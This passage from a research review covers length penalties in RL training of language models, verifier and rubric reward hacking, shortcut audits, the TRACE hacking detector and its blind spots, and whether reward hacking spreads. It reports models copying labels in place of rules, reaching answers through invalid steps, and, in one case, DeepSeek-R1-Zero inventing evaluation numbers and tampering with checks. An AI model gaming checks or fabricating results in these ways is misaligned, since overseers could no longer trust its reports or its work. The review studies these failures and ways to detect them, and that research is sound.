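Penalising only right answers removes the signal from groups that are entirely wrong, but leaves it in groups that are entirely right. Arora and Zanette show this for rewards spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1. The standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has an advantage of

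$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73,$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. When they trained with normalised advantages, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped with them. They therefore subtract the average reward of the other responses but do not divide by the standard deviation.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of treating wrong answers when training Qwen3-1.7B with standard GRPO for 1,200 steps. Every run gave a bonus for short right answers, and three also applied a length term to wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens per response. The table gives accuracy, with tokens per response in brackets.

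| Length term on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, run 1 | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.0% (2,977) | 84.4% (2,255) |
| None, run 2 | 87.8% (2,778) | 67.8% (970) | 59.6% (591) |
| Weight 0.01 | 87.8% (2,879) | 65.4% (1,005) | 65.8% (901) |
| Weight 0.05 | 88.0% (3,366) | 62.8% (832) | 61.8% (991) |
| Weight 0.10 | 86.8% (3,874) | 82.8% (1,812) | 66.2% (1,453) |

All five runs looked successful at step 400, with shorter responses and almost unchanged accuracy, but four then collapsed. Lee and colleagues conclude that collapse is almost inevitable when the reward includes a length term for wrong answers, and a matter of chance when it doesn't. Three runs are too few to support the first conclusion, especially since the run with the lowest final score had no such term. Their printed formula also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, while their mathematical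 analysis assumes the opposite, so the runs are better evidence than the analysis.

The proposed remedy, ACOER, gives a bonus only to short correct answers. It compares each answer's length with a moving average of the lengths of recent correct answers, and it weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. On MATH-500, the model trained with ACOER used 62% fewer tokens than it did before that training, and its accuracy was comparable.

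### Two kinds of over-shortening

A penalty can shorten the wrong responses even if average accuracy on one test looks fine. Li and colleagues compared a fixed token limit with Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, after training a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for 800 steps:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length control | 41.0% (12,885) | 87.2% (5,788) |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% (3,419) | 86.5% (1,438) |
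| Fixed limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8% (6,684) | 87.6% (2,918) |
| Relative penalty, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 41.4% (9,544) | 76.0% (1,349) |
| Relative penalty, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 41.3% (10,412) | 60.5% (1,265) |

The fixed limits hardly affected scores on the easier test but lowered them by 6 to 9 points on AIME, where problems need more working. The relative penalty mainly hurt scores on the easier test, with little effect on AIME. In one example, the model was asked to rotate the complex number $7 + 2i$ by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of thinking and answered $-2i$ instead of $-2 + 7i$.

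Li and colleagues trace this failure to the standard deviation in Arora and Zanette's formula. On easy problems, a model's correct answers become nearly equal in length. If their standard deviation is 10 tokens, an extra 20 tokens lowers the reward as much as an extra 2,000 would on a problem where the standard deviation is 1,000. The model therefore keeps shortening its answers to easy problems.

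GRPO's normalisation probably contributed too. Li and colleagues used the standard GRPO advantages, which Arora and Zanette had advised against for this reward, and trained for eight times as many steps. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 barely changed the length of MATH-500 responses, as expected if normalisation had cancelled most of the effect of $\alpha$. The experiment is a good reason for caution about combining this penalty with GRPO, but it doesn't fairly test Arora and Zanette's full method.

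### Rescaling the reward

Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³, is the method that Li and colleagues propose. It divides the task reward by a factor that grows with length:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half the average, and 0.60 at twice the average. Small differences in length have little effect on the reward because the average doesn't shrink to almost zero when a model's answers become similar in length, as the standard deviation can.

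When rewards are 0 or 1, multiplying the reward by a length factor has the same effect as penalising length only in right answers. The two methods differ when a reward model gives a continuous score, because such a score has no clear line between right and wrong. Li and colleagues tried applying the penalty only above a threshold score, but every threshold they tested gave lower rewards than plain GRPO. Multiplying has no threshold, and its effect grows gradually with the quality of the response.

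Rescaling can't protect every right answer from a negative advantage. If 15 of 16 responses are right, the group's average reward is close to the average reward of the right answers, so some of the longer right answers will probably fall below it. Li and colleagues settle for protecting a typical response, one with the best reward in its group and average length. At the start of training, they measure how often such a response's advantage would be at least 0, then choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps it there in nearly every group. They also drop groups in which every response has the top reward, since only length would be left to learn from.

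They trained distilled DeepSeek models on mathematics and code, and used a reward model to train Qwen3 models on chat. The table gives scores, with average token counts in brackets.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.0 (16,531) | 39.6 (13,054) | 45.2 (8,381) |
| Distilled 7B, AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
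| Distilled 7B, MATH-500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| Distilled 7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

GR³ used fewer tokens than GRPO in every row and scored higher in all but LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where it was 0.8 points behind. AlpacaEval shows a clear case of length inflation, since GRPO made responses almost three times as long but lowered the length-corrected score.

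Li and colleagues think GR³ improves accuracy because long responses spread the training signal over many unimportant tokens. Another possible reason is that training cut off mathematical responses at 16,384 tokens, close to the average length of the 1.5B model's AIME responses before training. A model that writes less finishes more of its attempts, so it can earn reward on more hard problems.

### Is there a best length?

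If both padding and over-shortening do harm, accuracy should peak somewhere in between. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) looked for this peak in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* by training three models with length penalties of different strengths. They kept the number of training steps the same across each model's runs on a given type of task. On AIME 2024, the best run of Qwen3-4B-Base with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty, the model scored 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens.

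A 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had a similar peak on all four mathematics tests and on two programming tests. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, and the run without a penalty did as well as the best penalised run or slightly better. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length throughout for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4-billion-parameter one. This was the hardest of the four mathematics tests, so even the longest responses may have been too short for the best accuracy.

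Truncation doesn't explain the decline at long lengths, because the pattern remained when Nohara and colleagues repeated the evaluation of the distilled model with a limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000. A lack of training doesn't explain the poor scores of very short responses either, since the runs that produced them also did worse when all the runs had the same computing time.

Their proposed explanation depends on how often a model gives the same answer when it attempts a problem repeatedly. They sampled 16 or 64 responses per problem and found the most common answer. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but a smaller share of the individual responses gave it. Suppose the most common answer is right on 60% of problems and 90% of responses agree with it. About 54% of responses are then right. If longer reasoning raises the accuracy of the most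 common answer to 70% but lowers agreement to 75%, only about 52.5% of responses are right. In this example, longer responses are better for a user who takes a majority vote but worse for one who samples a single response.

Yeo and colleagues found a similar peak when they varied the context window. With the same number of training samples, a Llama model performed better with an 8,000-token window than with one of 4,000 or 16,000. They think a model needs more training to make use of a longer window, so the best window size may increase as training continues.

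### Which designs work across models?

Han and colleagues trained four models using Dr. GRPO, with and without length penalties. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with token counts in brackets.

| Model | No penalty | O1-Pruner | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.4% (763) | 52.6% (572) | 52.1% (667) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% (1,031) | 67.8% (609) | 67.4% (579) |
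| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.9% (448) | 40.6% (393) | 40.8% (375) |
| Gemma3-1B | 31.8% (1,866) | 31.2% (1,530) | 31.3% (1,237) |

Both penalties shortened responses and reduced accuracy on every model. The tradeoff was favourable for Qwen3-4B, which used over 40% fewer tokens and lost less than 2 points of accuracy, but poor for Phi-3.5-mini, which used 12–16% fewer tokens and lost about 5 points. Phi-3.5-mini's responses were already short without a penalty, so there may have been less to remove.

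O1-Pruner shortens wrong answers too, yet it did not collapse here. One of the penalties that Nohara and colleagues used also applies to wrong answers:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - \beta\,\ell\,\max\!\left(\text{accuracy},\ \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

The penalty is stronger on problems that the model usually solves. One run with it failed, but a second run with the same settings succeeded. These results suggest that penalising wrong answers is risky but doesn't always end in collapse. Han and colleagues did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, which removes one cause of collapse. Nohara and colleagues did divide by it, but they trained for at most 480 steps, and the collapses that Lee and colleagues saw began later.

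Fixed length limits save the most tokens, but their effect on accuracy varies between models. Li and colleagues tested released models trained with DLER, which penalises responses over a fixed length. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from its starting model's 30.0% to 34.3% and used less than a quarter of the tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version also used about a quarter of its starting model's tokens, but accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5%.

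Group Filtered Policy Optimization trains only on selected responses, such as the shortest in each group, and has no length penalty. Nohara and colleagues tried to reproduce its reduction in length on two models by keeping the shortest 8 of 16 responses, but the models ended up writing longer responses than when trained without the filter. They suspect that discarding long wrong answers removed the training signal that would have discouraged such answers.

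The designs that shortened responses without a general loss of accuracy are GR³ and the self-aligned reward of Han and colleagues. The self-aligned reward doesn't measure length. It adds to the correctness reward a score for how much the question $q$ helps to predict the response $a$:

$$R_{\text{SA}} = \frac{\text{ppl}(a) - \text{ppl}(a \mid q)}{\text{ppl}(a)}$$

Here ppl is perplexity. Text that repeats earlier parts of the response is easy to predict even without the question, so padding lowers the score. Compared with no penalty, this reward shortened the four models' responses by 13–45% and raised each model's average accuracy slightly, by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

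GR³ worked on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but only with careful tuning. Li and colleagues set the strength of the length penalty, $\alpha$, to 0.33 for mathematics and code and to 0.00133, about 250 times smaller, for chat. When they raised it to 1.0 for mathematics, responses became much shorter and most of the benefit of training disappeared. Nohara and colleagues also found that the best strength varied between methods and models, so a weight that saves tokens without hurting accuracy on one model has to be tested again on another.

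## Does rewarding correct answers remove the problem?

Even a correctness reward depends only on the final answer. In the coin problem, a response that boxed a lucky guess of 203 would score 1, the same as Response A, which worked through the candidates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, points out that if the goal is sound reasoning, such a guess is a false positive, a response that earns a reward it shouldn't get. Answer matching is still a much better signal than format or length, because the model has to get the right answer somehow. But it ranks some policies differently from a reward for sound reasoning, which makes it hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and models do exploit the difference.

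### Listing labels instead of stating a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which it is easy to tell an answer that merely passes the check from a real solution. Each problem describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the problem and accepts it if every train gets the right label. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

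Suppose train 0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train 1 has a blue car and is westbound. A model can pass the check by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". This answer only copies the labels from the problem and can't classify a third train.

Helff and colleagues expose such lists by renaming every train and car, leaving colours and other attributes unchanged, and running the same output on the renamed problem. The red-car rule still gives the right labels, but the list fails because no train is named train 0 any more. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The test needs only the output, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

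The benchmark has 1,000 problems in four tiers of difficulty, and each model gets one attempt per problem. The last column counts only rules that pass the renamed check.

| Model | Shortcuts, easier 500 | Shortcuts, harder 500 | Solved, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
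| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 184 (74%) of the 250 hardest problems. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more real solutions and also took more shortcuts.

None of the models trained without RLVR took a shortcut, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with it. The released models are weak evidence for this. Two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either, OpenAI's training methods are presumed rather than documented, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. OLMo 3.1, which had more of the same training as OLMo 3, did begin to take shortcuts, but only on 13 problems.

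A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, using the original check as the reward for one and the renamed check for the other. They scored each copy on both checks, out of a maximum of 10. In the run rewarded on the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered one model and one kind of problem, but the runs differed only in the checker, so the weaker check very probably caused the shortcuts.

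Some shortcuts looked like rules. In one, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars, which it named. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. A simpler explanation is that the problem asked for a rule, so GPT-5 put its list in that form.

### Right answers from invalid steps

The renamed check works because a program can rerun the model's rule on a new problem. A program can't test a boxed final number this way, so in mathematics someone has to read the model's working.

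Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then examined responses that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, and found six kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't 0 | 34 |
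| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing a pattern for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then assuming it always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct value after a confused derivation that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

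Some of these are gaps a lenient examiner might forgive. Miracle steps are more serious, because the working contains no method that would solve another problem. In one case, the model had to find every pair of functions satisfying an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, tested it only at $n = 1$, and presented it as the only solution.

To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and searched for its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33–73% of problems, depending on the test. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with the other errors. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had memorised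 some of the answers, though they accept that the evidence is correlational. If they are right, a correctness reward reinforces recall as strongly as derivation.

Stronger models also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always through invalid reasoning. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 had invalid reasoning. The problems invite shortcuts, so these rates are probably higher than on an ordinary test.

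### Can a rubric check the reasoning?

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues propose rewarding the working. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric listing what a sound solution must do, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero. A 4-billion-parameter model, trained on Gemini's scores, then scores each response from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and this score replaces the correctness reward.

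Mang and colleagues measured the effect with a stricter version of pass@k, which counts a response only if its answer is correct and Gemini accepts its reasoning. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the score was 26.7% after training with rewards for correct answers and 62.6% after training with rubric-based rewards. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer solutions having more steps where errors can occur.

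Both scores may be too high, because a judge that reads 1,024 attempts has many chances to accept a bad one. The comparison between them is more reliable, although Gemini supplied the rubrics, the scorer's training data and the final verdicts. Human checks found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model. However, 17.6% of responses with a correct answer and the top rubric score had invalid reasoning, so a policy could still exploit the scorer.

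Rubrics for open-ended questions have shown this weakness more clearly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge model marked as met. Every 25 steps, three stronger models rechecked the criteria newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge often gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or for a claim that the response only implied.

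With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. But judges who saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Most of the gains were on criteria that require something to be present, which a model can meet more often by writing more. Responses became longer and more packed with claims, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. A rubric can therefore bring back the incentive for length that a correctness reward avoids.

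### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues audited newer models' solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for shortcuts. A solution counted as a shortcut if it replaced the step the problem is meant to test with searching, guessing, or recalling an answer and checking that it fits. A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions for easy problems, 28.3% for olympiad problems, and 37.4% for problems from Humanity's Last Exam. On the harder problems, the share of credited answers that relied on shortcuts was highest for GPT-4.1, at 44.1%, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%, among the eleven models.

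Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found primes with the right product. This search proves the answer, because a number has only one prime factorisation, but Ren and colleagues count it as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. The most common shortcut in physics is to guess a formula that fits the given facts, which may not prove the answer because other formulas could fit them too.

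The panel also made mistakes on 293 solutions labelled by experts, missing 39% of the shortcuts and flagging 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the panel found fewer shortcuts than the experts did. The panel did undercount in this sample, where 35% of solutions were shortcuts. But with the same error rates, it would overcount wherever the true share was below about 30%, so the lower figures for individual models could be too high.

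The most informative experiment asked three strong models not to take shortcuts and let them decline to answer. The table compares their results under the standard prompt and the strictest one:

| | Standard prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions flagged as shortcuts | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Correct answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Correct answers without a shortcut | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

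The results in the third row fell slightly when shortcuts were banned. They should have risen if the models could have derived the answers they had guessed, so on these problems the models mostly took shortcuts where they lacked the ability to derive the answer. The audit compares finished models and doesn't vary their training, so it can't establish that correctness rewards caused the models to take shortcuts. In the GPT and Gemini families, newer versions took fewer shortcuts.

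### Measuring how early an answer passes

Reading a model's reasoning won't reveal cheating if the model writes plausible reasoning that had no part in producing the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called TRACE that doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. The test is based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a cheating model should be able to give a passing answer early in its reasoning.

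TRACE cuts the chain of thought at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a model that solves problems honestly passes 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, for an area of about 0.28. A model that copies a leaked answer might pass 60%, 90%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the time, for an area of about 0.93. TRACE counts scores above the average score before training as hacking.

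To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one, the prompt included the answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and the models learned to work through the problem normally and then add a minus sign to the answer. They compared the method with a larger model that read the reasoning.

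For a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the model reading the reasoning. F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flagged responses that are hacks. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the model reading the reasoning scored below 0.1. TRACE also worked when only a quarter of the training problems contained the leak. Response length did not help detect cheating, because it changed in much the same way without it.

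TRACE has several blind spots:

- It needs written reasoning. One small model learned to skip it altogether, and so did the model that collapsed to nine-token responses in the experiment by Mule and colleagues.
- On multiple-choice questions and knights-and-knaves puzzles, a model may guess early without any loophole.
- A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer also gets a high score, so length inflation can look like cheating.
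- If the starting model already cheats, the threshold is too high. Memorised answers could cause the same problem.
- Training a model to lower its score would probably teach it to delay the passing answer. Wang and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

The planted loopholes were also simple. When decoding the leaked answer took some calculation, the model tended to write the calculation down, and reading its reasoning worked better. The two methods are therefore more useful together.

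### When do checker errors matter?

A checker can also be wrong about the answer itself. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and let $\rho^-$ be the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, the average reward $\tilde r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*.$$

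If a checker wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect answers ($\rho^+ = 0.2$) and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones ($\rho^- = 0.1$), incorrect answers earn an average reward of 0.2 and correct ones 0.9, so correct answers lead by 0.7 instead of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this lead, called $J$, affects the direction of training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that random errors mainly slow learning when $J$ is positive, that the model learns nothing when $J$ is zero, and that incorrect answers come to dominate when $J$ is negative.

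Experiments mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when training reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when it reversed none. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a policy can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker for long sums of decimals. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common marker for displayed equations, the models stopped using the marker and then learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. When it rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese.

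Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models kept doing the arithmetic with "Certainly", but with "python" they wrote code they couldn't run and invented its output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how well the responses containing a trigger $t$ would have done under a perfect checker:

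$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses with the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage computed from true correctness. A common trigger with negative $C(t)$ leads to collapse, because training reinforces a habit that gives worse answers. With positive $C(t)$, accuracy usually rises and then stalls once nearly every response earns the reward. Rare triggers with negative $C(t)$ tend to disappear.

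The checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to the final results. When the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the true value, accuracy levelled off. A checker that accepted errors on only one side made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, because training pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing collapse required one on every second step.

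A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a flaw in how its answers are checked. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common over 800 steps. In another experiment, however, a language-model judge tended to accept responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

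For mathematics, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, which is less harmful than accepting wrong ones. Language-model judges recognise more correct answers but are easier to fool. Either kind of checker can still reward unsound reasoning that reaches a correct answer if it checks only the answer.

### Does reward hacking spread?

A model that learns to exploit one reward might become more likely to exploit others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with files and programming tools, which could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3, whose later training relied mainly on example responses, used shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, used them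 in 13.9%.

In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the submission checker, which only required the report to contain three numbers, and made up plausible ones to go with an empty model file. This resembles a format hack, but R1-Zero's most common exploits were skipping required steps and tampering with the evaluation.

The gap between the two models is large and appeared in all four families of tasks. Thaman cautions that the models differed in their whole post-training, so the comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap. The comparison also doesn't isolate format or length hacks, and it can't separate the effect of R1-Zero's format reward from the effects of the correctness reward and the rest of the training.

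According to Thaman's summary, *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on many harmless examples of reward hacking, which made them exploit new kinds of reward and sometimes led to unrelated harmful behaviour. The tasks state how the answer will be graded and leave an obvious way to cheat. For example, a thank-you note is scored by counting phrases like "grateful", so a model can pad the note with them. This is close to the hacks that format and length rewards encourage, but the training set mixed different hacks, so this study doesn't isolate format or length either. The models were also trained on examples of cheating, whereas a policy trained on a format reward has to discover the hack itself.

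Later evidence suggests that hacks learned by reinforcement learning spread mainly to similar tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in programming environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on new programming problems with no honest solution rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks, but the model already cheated often on those, so the rate had less room to rise.

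Hacks can also pass from one model to another through training data. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 1.2% of the example solutions contained cheating. After learning from these examples, two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance only levelled off. There were too few models to show that the examples made cheating more common, but the examples may have made it more damaging.

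A direct test of format rewards would be to train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with the reward and one without, and then run both on Thaman's tasks. A similar pair of runs could test a length reward.
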